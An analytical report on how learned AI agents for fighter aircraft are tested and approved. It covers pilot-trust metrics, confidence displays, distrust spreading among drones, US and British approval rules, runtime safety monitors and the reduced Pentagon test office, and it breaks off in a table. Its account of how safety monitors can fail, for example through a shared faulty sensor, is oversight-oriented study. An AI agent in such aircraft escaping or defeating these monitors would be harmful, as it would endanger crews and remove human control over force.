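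Highland and colleagues found three potential indicators of trust. One was disengagement, when the pilot took control away from the agent. Javorsek told Aerospace Testing International that time per disengagement was a major metric for the programme, and compared it to the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report:

*time per disengagement* = *time with the agent in control* / *number of times the pilot took over*.

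A pilot who takes over three times in an hour scores 20 minutes, the average time per takeover, but an hour without a takeover gives only a lower bound on the score. By the same reasoning as for flights without a failure, that hour is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one takeover every 20 minutes. The score also depends on the fights, because pilots will take over more often if the team sets up closer passes, even if they trust the AI just as much.

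Another indicator was the cross-check ratio, roughly the time the pilot spent checking on the agent divided by the time he spent on his other work. If he looked outside for 20 seconds of every minute and at his task for the other 40, the ratio would be 0.5. Distrust makes a pilot look outside more, but so does curiosity, and fighter pilots learn early in training never to lose sight of the opponent.

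The third indicator, workload, is probably the weakest. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis from the same university, Thompson (2022) set out to identify what drives workload while an autonomous pilot flies. Possible causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks and the information on the displays. If workload rises whenever the opponent comes close, a team must remove that effect before attributing the rest to distrust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) left physiological measures of trust out of a study of Army aviators because these track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

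Using the three indicators together helps, since a pilot who looks out constantly, works hard and takes over early is unlikely to be trusting the agent. Highland and colleagues also validated the indicators against the usual questionnaires, which gives some assurance that they measure trust and not just excitement, but also means that the questionnaires' faults carry over to the indicators.

The researchers could not yet label the trust they measured as appropriate, excessive or too low, and left this for future work. A pilot who never takes over may be complacent, or he may have a good agent. To find out which, a team has to know what would have happened if he had taken over, and in the L-29 flights the agent had no record of its own to compare with his trust. The sample of nine pilots was also small. If each flew all nine vignettes, there were 81 episodes, but if episodes with the same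 pilot had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as 16 independent episodes.

### Trust that rises without a better agent

DARPA planned to continue this work with a real agent. In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted a "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA expected trust-calibration flights in the X-62A to follow later that year.

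The Iowa laboratory was still using the L-29s in 2024, when it brought two of them to Edwards for 30 days, partly for Have Fortitude, a research project by school instructors. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, describes the project's aim as "developing trust in autonomy", in support of ACE. Major Kyle Smith, a test pilot and then a doctoral student at Iowa, said the deployment had produced data for several research efforts.

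*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment that may have been one of them. The researchers wanted to help pilots divide their attention between watching the agent and doing other useful work. Pilots again went through live combat manoeuvres while doing tasks related to the fight, once with a new attention calibration system and once without. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload.

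The agents were only "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft. This hardly affects the finding about tasks and workload, since pilots who believe that software is flying will divide their attention in much the same way whether or not it is. It matters much more for the finding about trust. Assuming the flying was equally good in both conditions, as a fair comparison requires, the pilots' trust rose although the agents had not improved. In the terms of SoarTech's test, *T* rose and *A* stayed the same. That is an improvement if the pilots had trusted the agents too little, and a danger if they had already trusted them enough. Smith and Schnell accurately write of calibrating attention and "affecting" trust, but their result does not show that trust became better calibrated.

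A pilot who looks at the agent less often is also more likely to miss a fault. For example, suppose he glances at the fight every *t* seconds, and a fault in the agent becomes visible *d* seconds before it is too late to take over. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that he sees it in time is *d*/*t*, or 1 if *d* is larger than *t*. With *d* at 4 seconds, a pilot who looks every 5 seconds will catch 80 per cent of such faults. If a display persuades him that every 10 seconds is enough, he will catch 40 per cent. A good attention system would make him look more often when a fault is likely and less often when it isn't, so that he catches more faults with fewer glances. Testing for this means making the agent fail without warning and counting how many failures pilots catch with and without the system.

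### A win probability on the visor

SoarTech tried to give pilots better grounds for their trust by showing them how the agent was doing. Taylor describes a virtual-reality cockpit in which the agent normally flew the dogfight and the pilot, busy with other work, could take over at any time. The display followed the pilot's head, so he saw the same symbols wherever he looked. After interviewing pilots, the team concluded that pilots wanted to know about safety, performance and the state of the fight, and designed a symbol for each.

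| Symbol | What the pilot saw | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way this was moving | The agent |
| Win estimate | The chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, for example 75 per cent | A separate program, using the agent's past results in similar situations |
| Manoeuvre | The direction and force of a turn some seconds ahead, with a spoken warning before high g | The agent |

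Earlier research gave some reason to expect this to work. Taylor cites an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which people who saw a system's changing confidence in itself calibrated their trust better than people who knew only its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue prompting users to reconsider their trust, and all four improved calibration. They advise showing such a cue only when trust needs correcting.

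Pilots who tried SoarTech's display found the situation symbol useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive, in line with that advice. The manoeuvre symbol did not fully work during the evaluation. The team expected it to be more helpful in real flight, because a 6 g turn without warning hurts the pilot.

The team had the most trouble with the win estimate, which they found hard to compute and thought would be useful only if it was reliable. An estimate of 75 per cent is reliable if the agent wins about three-quarters of the fights in which the display shows it. To check this to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, a team needs about 72 independent fights in which the display showed that figure, and additional fights for every other figure. Readings taken a second apart in the same fight don't count separately, because they share an outcome. The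 estimate is also based on earlier fights in similar situations, so it will be least reliable in an unfamiliar situation, when the pilot most needs it. Taylor thought the solution was probably to combine the agent's self-assessment with an outside one.

Even a perfect estimate gives the pilot only *A*. Whether he should take over at 75 per cent depends on his own chances from the same position, which he has to judge himself. If the agent has already got him into trouble, a 30 per cent chance may be better than he would have flying by hand.

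Taylor's team also had to rely on the agents' developers for good display data, and different agents did not produce equivalent data. The agent reassessed the fight several times a second, far faster than a pilot can read, so the team had to make the symbols update more slowly. Averaging a flickering number over the last two seconds, for example, would steady it but make it lag by about one second.

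A poor display can also lower a pilot's trust in an agent that is flying well. Taylor points out that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the agent less. A manufacturer may be reluctant to install such a display.

### Four drones, one of them faulty

A pilot who supervises several uncrewed aircraft has to decide how far to trust each of them. In earlier laboratory work, which Keller and Rice began in 2009, people who saw one unreliable aid make mistakes also lost trust in reliable aids next to it. Psychologists call this the pull-down or contagion effect. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who had also studied trust in Auto-GCAS, wanted to know whether it occurs in fighter pilots. He and four colleagues published the answer as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

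In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator took four drones on an attack against a ground target. There were six scenarios, and in four of them one drone lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. Nothing went wrong in the other two. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the fault before an air battle manager told him about it over the headset. At the end he chose one drone to strike an important target, and rated his trust, his workload and the severity of the fault on seven-point scales. In some scenarios all four drones were of one type, called either SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each. The researchers planned for 16 pilots.

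*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of thirteen pilots. A faulty drone added to their workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. Mixing two types of drone made no detectable difference either. Lyons, one of the researchers, said they had found no evidence that distrust of one drone spread to the others, but that the sample was small and other researchers needed to replicate the study.

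His caution is justified. With 13 pilots, a simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a faulty drone has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if the average shift is about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual shifts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate contagion effect. The choice of a drone for the strike is also a coarse measure, because a pilot who chose at random would avoid the faulty drone in all four scenarios 32 per cent of the time. The fault was also mild. A drone that lags and then catches up may not reduce a pilot's trust in the other drones, but one that turned towards the pilot's own aircraft might.

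Lyons and his colleagues treat contagion as a bias, which is right if the drones' faults are unrelated. But drones that run the same learned agent share its weaknesses. If a pilot thinks there is an even chance that a fault comes from the shared software rather than a loose part in one aircraft, he should think there is at least an even chance that the other three have it too. He should worry less about drones with different software. Judging the four drones separately, as the pilots did, was therefore sound for a mechanical fault but might be a mistake for a software one. The pilots showed no sign of distinguishing SNAKE from LION in this way, perhaps because, as Lyons suspected, the scenario gave them little reason to think about the two types.

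### Whether reliance follows evidence

People adjust their trust when they quickly learn whether the machine was right. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft combined their sensor data into a score for each possible air-defence radar. A score above 80 per cent meant the participant should treat the radar as real, not a decoy, and attack it. After each decision, participants saw whether they had been right. About every 45 seconds, a tablet prompted them to rate their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. Participants also followed the advice more often when it was good.

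Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed later in a mission. Their design can't establish this because the missions also differed in how many recommendations were good. By their description, the mission that began well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that began badly had two, which may partly explain the difference in trust. For two of the missions, their table also gives a different sequence from their description.

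Participants in the study also wore wireless wristbands, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the signal, and only the heart data were usable. Heart rate showed a statistically significant difference around the moments when participants learned the truth, but the difference was only about a fourteenth of a standard deviation, too small to judge an individual pilot's trust. CAE, the training company that employs both researchers, paid for the study and had developed the rating method the study validated.

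In a related project, *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried to infer trust from gaze, using 22 people who had supervised simulated rescue drones. They labelled each person's trust high or low by comparing it with that person's own median rating, which removes differences in how people use the scale. But a model trained on these labels can detect only whether someone trusts the system more than usual, so a pilot who always trusted it too much would still be labelled "low" some of the time. The researchers also excluded six people whose ratings varied too little, though a test team would especially want to find a pilot whose trust never changes, however the agent performs.

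When it is harder to see how reliable automation is, pilots may not adjust how much they use it. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 Army aviators four simulated tasks to do at once, such as tracking a target and managing fuel-like resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The automation was 90 per cent reliable in some of the five-minute trials and 70 per cent in others, but the aviators used it about equally in both. Their answers to trust questionnaires, before or after the trials, did not predict how much they used it. They handed over some kinds of task more readily than others, and were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

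A sample of 17 could be too small to show a weak relationship, and a desktop test is very different from a dogfight. The aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference in reliability. Ten automated actions would produce about three errors at the lower reliability and one at the higher, which is easy to miss while managing other tasks. Fighter pilots will have the same problem, since they have few fights with any one version of an agent and are busy during all of them. Even so, the result counts against using either questionnaires or reliance alone, because the aviators' stated trust did not show how they would act, and their reliance was a poor guide to how good the automation was.

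A team can find out how much a pilot's reliance reveals. It could let the same pilots fly with a good agent and a deliberately worse one, without telling them which was which. The L-29 would suit this well, because the safety pilot in front can carry out bad inputs as easily as good ones and stop when the situation becomes dangerous. Suppose pilots leave the good agent in control in 90 per cent of fights and the bad one in 40 per cent. Seeing a pilot leave an unknown agent in control then multiplies the odds that it is a good one by

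0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

If pilots leave both agents in control in 90 per cent of fights, the factor is 1. A commander who hears that his pilots nearly always rely on the agent then learns only about his pilots.

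## The official route to operational use

A squadron can't use a learned agent in combat until a series of officials has approved it, even if pilots trust it and rely on it in tests. In the United States, the approvals come roughly in the order below, though some overlap.

| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | Numerical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight clearance and airworthiness | Air Force airworthiness engineers and the programme manager | Engineering analysis, ground tests and a list of hazards | Yes, for the probability of accidents |
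| Developmental test | The programme manager, with Pentagon oversight of large programmes | Measured performance against the specification | Only what the specification contains |
| Operational test | AFOTEC runs the test and reports; DOT&E approves the plans of programmes it oversees and reports on them | Missions with ordinary crews | Only what the programme's requirements contain |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The weapon's design, effects and intended use | No |
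| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials | Test results, safeguards and training | None in the directive |
| Fielding | The official in charge of the acquisition, with the command that will use the system | All of the above | No general one |

### Permission to fly

A test team needs permission to fly before it can collect evidence in the air, and this requires airworthiness engineers to find that the aircraft is safe within stated limits. For early tests, these limits can be narrow, such as one aircraft over one test range with a safety pilot aboard. A squadron needs a much broader approval that covers routine flying by ordinary crews.

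The engineers take their criteria from MIL-HDBK-516, a Pentagon handbook whose 516C edition dates from December 2014. It covers everything from wing strength to computers. Each programme picks the criteria that apply to its aircraft and agrees with the engineers how to show that the aircraft meets them.

Some danger always remains, and programmes rate it with MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which combines the severity of a possible accident with its likelihood. On the standard's example scale, an accident is "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million per flight hour, or per another unit of exposure that the programme chooses. An agent that fled from every enemy could meet the standard, which covers only accidents.

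Nobody could confirm such a low probability by flying, since that would take about three million accident-free hours. Engineers therefore rely heavily on examining how developers built the software, which is difficult when the software is a learned agent.

### Why a learned agent is hard to certify

Suppose an aircraft must not go below 1,000 feet except to land. In conventional software, engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and link every piece of code to a requirement and a test. An inspector can follow the links in both directions to find requirements nobody implemented or code nobody asked for. For software that could cause a fatal accident by itself, MIL-STD-882E calls for analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth testing.

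In a learned agent, the same requirement may exist only as a penalty in the reward function. Training spreads its effect over thousands or millions of weights, so an inspector can't identify the weights that keep the aircraft above 1,000 feet.

The usual check that testing is complete doesn't work well either. Testers of critical software make sure that their tests have run every line and branch of the code. But a simple neural network does the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a single test can run nearly all its code without showing how it would respond to a different input.

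Retraining an agent can also mean retesting skills that the training wasn't meant to change. An engineer who corrects one module of conventional software can often show that the others don't depend on it, and then needs to retest only the connected parts. But retraining an agent to evade missiles better may change every weight, including those it uses to attack. Earlier test results therefore apply to the new version only to the extent that regression tests show it still behaves like the old one.

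When Valpiani said in 2024 that no path to certification existed for aircraft controlled by machine learning, civil regulators were already working on one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its guidance paper on machine learning that March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI later that year. EASA proposed more detailed guidance in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have also been jointly drafting a process standard (ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe).

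Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers provide evidence about how they made the model instead of linking requirements to code. They define the conditions in which the model may operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and measure its performance on data not used in training. They freeze the model before it enters service.

This could work well for a camera system that recognises runways, because someone can label each picture with the right answer. An air-combat agent produces its own training data by flying in a simulator, and most of its decisions can't be labelled with a right answer. EASA's 2024 paper covers models trained on labelled and unlabelled data but leaves this kind of training, reinforcement learning, for later. Civil rules don't bind the US Air Force, though military engineers often borrow them. A developer had more guidance at the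 end of 2026 than in 2024, but there still seems to be no accepted way to certify the kind of agent that flew the X-62A.

### Certifying the monitor instead

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by leaving the agent uncertified and certifying a simpler program that monitors it. The standards body ASTM published a practice for this, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. A monitor compares the state of the aircraft with a set of limits. If the aircraft nears a limit, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers have certified by ordinary methods. The X-62A's safety trips follow the same pattern.

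Suppose the agent brings the aircraft to a limit *d* times per flight hour, and the monitor, the switch or the backup fails on a share *q* of those occasions. The rate of accidents from this cause is then

*accidents per hour* = *d* × *q*.

If *d* is 2 and *q* is one in ten million, there will be one accident in five million hours. If retraining makes the agent reach its limits five times as often, there will be one in a million hours. Engineers need to know only roughly how often the agent reaches a limit, and don't need to know why. To establish *q*, they can run a simple monitor through tens of millions of simulated cases, and may be able to prove some of its properties mathematically. Retraining the agent doesn't change the monitor, so most of this evidence remains valid, although the new agent may approach the limits in ways that nobody simulated.

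The multiplication is wrong if one fault affects both programs. An agent and a monitor that get the aircraft's height from the same faulty sensor could both receive a safe reading while the aircraft dives into the ground. Separate sensors reduce this risk but add weight and cost.

An uncrewed jet also needs a more capable backup system than the X-62A, whose backup only has to steady the aircraft until the safety pilot takes over. With nobody aboard, the backup may have to fly the jet home and land it, possibly without a radio link, and engineers have to certify those functions too.

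A monitor can't check tactics in the same way. It can detect from height, speed and angle of descent that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but no measurements at the start of a turn can show whether the turn is a good one, because that depends on what the opponent does next. A program that could reliably tell good tactics from bad would be about as complicated as the agent and just as hard to certify.

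Weapons are a partial exception. A monitor can block a missile launch unless an operator has approved the target and the aircraft is inside the permitted area, but it can't check whether the operator approved the right target.

Strict limits may even cause aircraft to lose fights. If a trip disconnects the agent while it is dodging a missile, the aircraft will stop dodging and fly steadily within the limits, which makes it easier to hit. The Air Force could widen the limits in wartime and accept more accidents in exchange for fewer losses to the enemy. It would need good estimates of the agent's combat performance to know whether the exchange was worthwhile.

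### Developmental and operational test

Once an aircraft is cleared to fly, developmental testers check whether the agent meets its specification. The specification sets the numbers the agent has to reach, so an agent with an undemanding one can pass easily. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the test strategies of the largest programmes his office oversees and gives independent advice on others.

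CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance, and recommends that programme offices keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. This is reasonable for a young technology, but the team should keep a few measures unchanged so it can tell whether the latest version is better than the first.

The detailed advice on developmental test comes from guidebooks, which aren't binding. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The slides list a dedicated instruction for developmental test as a future document.

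The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 sets binding rules for the operational testing of AI, but it excludes reinforcement learning. Removing that exclusion would not be enough to extend the manual, because its procedures are written for models trained on a fixed dataset. Testers must keep a separate dataset that developers never see and that has no examples in common with the developers' own. They must also report measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it detects). These requirements suit software that identifies tanks in photographs, but an agent that learned by fighting in a simulator has no comparable dataset, and precision and recall don't measure whether it won.

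Testers could still apply the principle behind the independent data by withholding opponents and starting positions instead of pictures. The developers would know that their agent had to fight competent pilots, but not which tactics those pilots would use. This would make it harder to tune the agent to the test.

Other parts of the manual would suit combat agents with little change. The manual requires testers to attack the AI deliberately, for example by deceiving its sensors or corrupting its training data. They must also support plans for returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it misbehaves. A squadron would need this if an update made its agent worse.

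After an operational test, AFOTEC and DOT&E report on whether the system is effective and suitable. A bad report is embarrassing, but officials may still approve full production once the test is complete. Programmes can also take the faster "middle tier" route, which is for prototypes and quick fielding. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests.

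### Legal review

Military lawyers review every new weapon before the services acquire it. They ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a treaty bans it. An air-to-air missile that has been in service for decades passes easily. Adding a learned agent raises new legal questions mainly if the agent chooses the missile's targets, because the lawyers must then consider whether commanders can direct the combined system at military targets only.

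The law sets no maximum error rate, so the lawyers have no fixed number to compare test results with. Their approval covers the weapon in its intended use, and commanders still have to judge whether each attack is lawful. The review also applies to modified weapons, which raises the question of how much retraining counts as a modification.

Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that limits repeated reviews, but only for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If the Pentagon extended this rule to learned agents, testers would have to decide after every retraining whether the change was material, and they often couldn't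 know without testing the agent again.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a further review under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before fielding, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

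The review covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if software finds and tracks possible targets, ranks them and times the shot. An agent could therefore fly a whole dogfight against an enemy a pilot had selected, and choose the best moment to fire, without senior review. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft.

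This division makes sense if the main danger is that software will attack the wrong people, and the directive's stated purpose is to prevent such "unintended engagements". But it means an agent's skill in combat may get no attention at this level. It also gives great weight to the operator's choice. An operator with three seconds to approve the target at the top of the software's list has formally selected it, even though the software did most of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

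Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review too. An operator-supervised system that selects only materiel targets doesn't need it if the system defends bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or defends uncrewed vehicles on operations. An uncrewed jet that shot down missiles aimed at it, with an operator watching, would probably qualify.

When the review applies, the officials must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The system must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Testers must have assessed its reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

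The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" and the chance of an unintended engagement to be down to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for either. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Flexibility is understandable in a policy that covers everything from sea drones to missile defences. But without a number, two groups of officials could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same 20 successful trials.

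Parts of the text fit a behaviour tree much better than a neural network. For example, after initial operational testing, testers may have to retest each new "operating state" of the system, and if the table of possible moves between states changes, they may have to retest the whole system. An engineer can list the states of a behaviour tree, but a network responds to a continuous range of speeds, distances and angles, so the only states to list are those of the surrounding system, such as agent on, agent off and backup flying.

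Officials must also verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a modified weapon needs new reviews, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The two rules leave a programme to decide whether a retrained agent is a corrected version of the old one or a new system, and the directive gives no way to measure the difference. Comparing how often the two versions act differently in the same thousand situations would be a reasonable start, though a change in one rare situation could matter more than many small changes.

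The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would write notification requirements for these waivers into federal law. The requirements would make waivers harder to use quietly but would not prevent them.

### Which rules are in force

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions, because people often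 confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it may have issued one without releasing it.

An annual review would let the Pentagon keep up with the technology, but it could cause problems for agents already in development, since a team might plan its tests under one edition and present the results under the next.

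The manual on operational testing of AI and its parent, the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. Both were still listed in July 2026 on *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the policy page of the department's test office, DOT&E. They may soon change, because the office announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners.

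A new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one, JCIDS, on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Directive 3000.09 still refers programmes to the JCIDS manual for some of their safeguards, so that part was already out of date when the White House ordered an update.

### The cut to the independent test office

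Directive 3000.09 gives DOT&E much of the work of making its broad phrases precise. The office oversees standards for the operational testing of autonomous weapons, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and decides when changes call for new tests. It also issued manual 5000.101, so it would presumably write the missing rules for reinforcement learning. It now has to do this work with about half its former civilian posts.

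GAO's figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June after Hegseth's order, and 45 in January 2026. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the cut, so some of the 89 civilian posts were probably vacant.

In his memo, Hegseth presented the cut as a way to reduce bureaucracy and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. That is nearly $6 million for each of the 52 civilians who were to go, so he must have expected most of the savings to come from elsewhere, presumably from contractors. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, although leaders could ask to keep people they needed.

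There is a case for a smaller office. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, a think-piece on the reform, presents the reorganisation as a chance to increase agility, reduce friction and concentrate on the tasks the law requires. DOT&E wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. This could be valuable for learned agents, because sorties are scarce and each team could use the others' data. But contractors choose conditions that suit their development plans, and their early flights test software that is later replaced, so somebody independent has to decide which of those flights count.

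The effects GAO reported in June 2026 suggest the office has less capacity to do this. Its action officers, who each assess particular weapons, said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought the cuts made weapons more likely to reach the forces with undocumented operational faults. A work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months because a contractor ran the database. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

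These officers had an interest in describing the cut as harmful, but the figures support them. The office removed about a third of the programmes from its oversight list, yet the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. It may take years to find out whether the cut allowed a weapon with a hidden fault to enter service.

In its annual report, the office maintained that it had kept its objectivity and independence. Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, who signed the report as acting director, to run the reduced office, so Quade's assurance isn't enough to prove it. More encouragingly, the report commits the office to designed experiments, rigorous statistics and checking simulations against physical tests. An office with few people can still insist on these, but not in detail for every programme.

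GAO has separately made 13 recommendations on weapon-testing policy. They include involving testers in acquisition strategies and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Early involvement would be particularly useful for an agent, because testers could ask for recordings and withheld scenarios before the developers had finished training. It also takes more of the testers' time.

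### Fielding and who accepts the risk

Directive 3000.09 defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition does not include tests, exercises or experiments. An operational squadron can therefore fly an agent in an exercise without the weapon counting as fielded. The acquisition official in charge of the programme decides whether to buy and deliver the weapon, and the command that will use it decides when its units are ready. Neither has to wait for a particular win rate unless the programme's requirements include one.

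The organisations involved may soon change. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone work together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and were due to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch on operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

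Combining these jobs would shorten the time between a test and a fix. It would also bring back some of the conflict of interest that led to AFOTEC's creation. How serious the conflict became would depend on whether AFOTEC and DOT&E could still review the results, and on whether the command took on combat aircraft as well as smaller drones.

Under MIL-STD-882E, larger risks must be accepted by more senior officials. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. The executive responsible for a group of programmes accepts serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks. Representatives of the users must also agree to serious and high risks. A possible fatal accident counts as a medium risk if it is improbable, and becomes serious or high as its probability rises. This method works for a worn bearing with a known failure rate, but an official may have to accept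 the risk of a learned agent when nobody can estimate the probability of an accident well.

Responsibility for using AI, as opposed to buying it, rests with commanders. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the White House's 2026 memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Under the memo on drone defences, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules make sense when enemy drones are already overhead, but for a new combat agent they could make approval the easier choice for an official who has doubts but no proof.

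Britain makes the people who operate the aircraft more directly responsible for the risk of fatal accidents. Its military aviation rules name "duty holders", senior officers in the flying organisation who are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do so has to stop the activity or refer it to a superior. Britain tightened this system after an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan found that responsibility for safety had become very unclear.

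The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, assess the ethical risks of each project, and refer greater risks to more senior people. Existing safety rules still apply, so a duty holder would remain accountable for an aircraft that an AI agent was flying. JSP 936 contains no pass mark for air combat because it covers everything from office software to weapons.

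The British arrangement has an advantage when software changes often. An officer who is personally accountable for the flying has a strong reason to check that the current agent is the one whose risk he accepted, and he has the authority to ground it if nobody can confirm that. But he will usually know less about machine learning than the engineers advising him, and they work from the same few trials as their American colleagues.

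## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: a production decision made while testing continues

On 17 June 2026, the US Air Force ordered two kinds of uncrewed combat jet before it had finished testing either. Air Force Materiel Command lists contracts under that date with General Atomics for the YFQ-42A and Anduril for the YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A had been flying for ten months and the YFQ-44A for about eight.

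The Air Force awarded the contracts four months ahead of schedule, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. It bought both designs, although not long before it had planned to choose between them by October, according to Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2*. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. ExecutiveGov gives an intermediate goal of 500 by 2032.

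### The aircraft and its two layers of software

A successful CCA test may have been a test of the aircraft, its flight autonomy or its mission autonomy. The aircraft is the airframe, engine, sensors and weapon mountings. Flight autonomy is the software that taxis the jet, takes off, keeps it stable and follows a route. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a tactical order, for instance where to fly to get a shot at an approaching fighter. Learned agents did this job on the X-62A. The Air Force does not appear to have said how much of the CCAs' mission autonomy is learned and how much is hand-written rules.

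For the tests, Collins Aerospace supplied mission autonomy software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI supplied it for the YFQ-44A, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Both software packages connect to the aircraft through a government-owned standard, so the Air Force can replace the software without replacing the jet. In June, the Air Force chose six companies, including both aircraft makers, to compete for mission-autonomy work over six years.

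This makes the production decision easier to defend, because ordering airframes does not commit the Air Force to a poor agent. But it also makes the test record harder to use. Six suppliers and two aircraft could produce 12 combinations, and in February the Air Force named only two of them. A jet delivered in 2029 may carry software that nobody had flown on that type of aircraft when the Air Force placed the order.

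### What the published tests exercised

| Date in 2026 | Event | Mainly exercised | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February | YFQ-42A flies with Collins's software | Mission autonomy | One flight of four hours |
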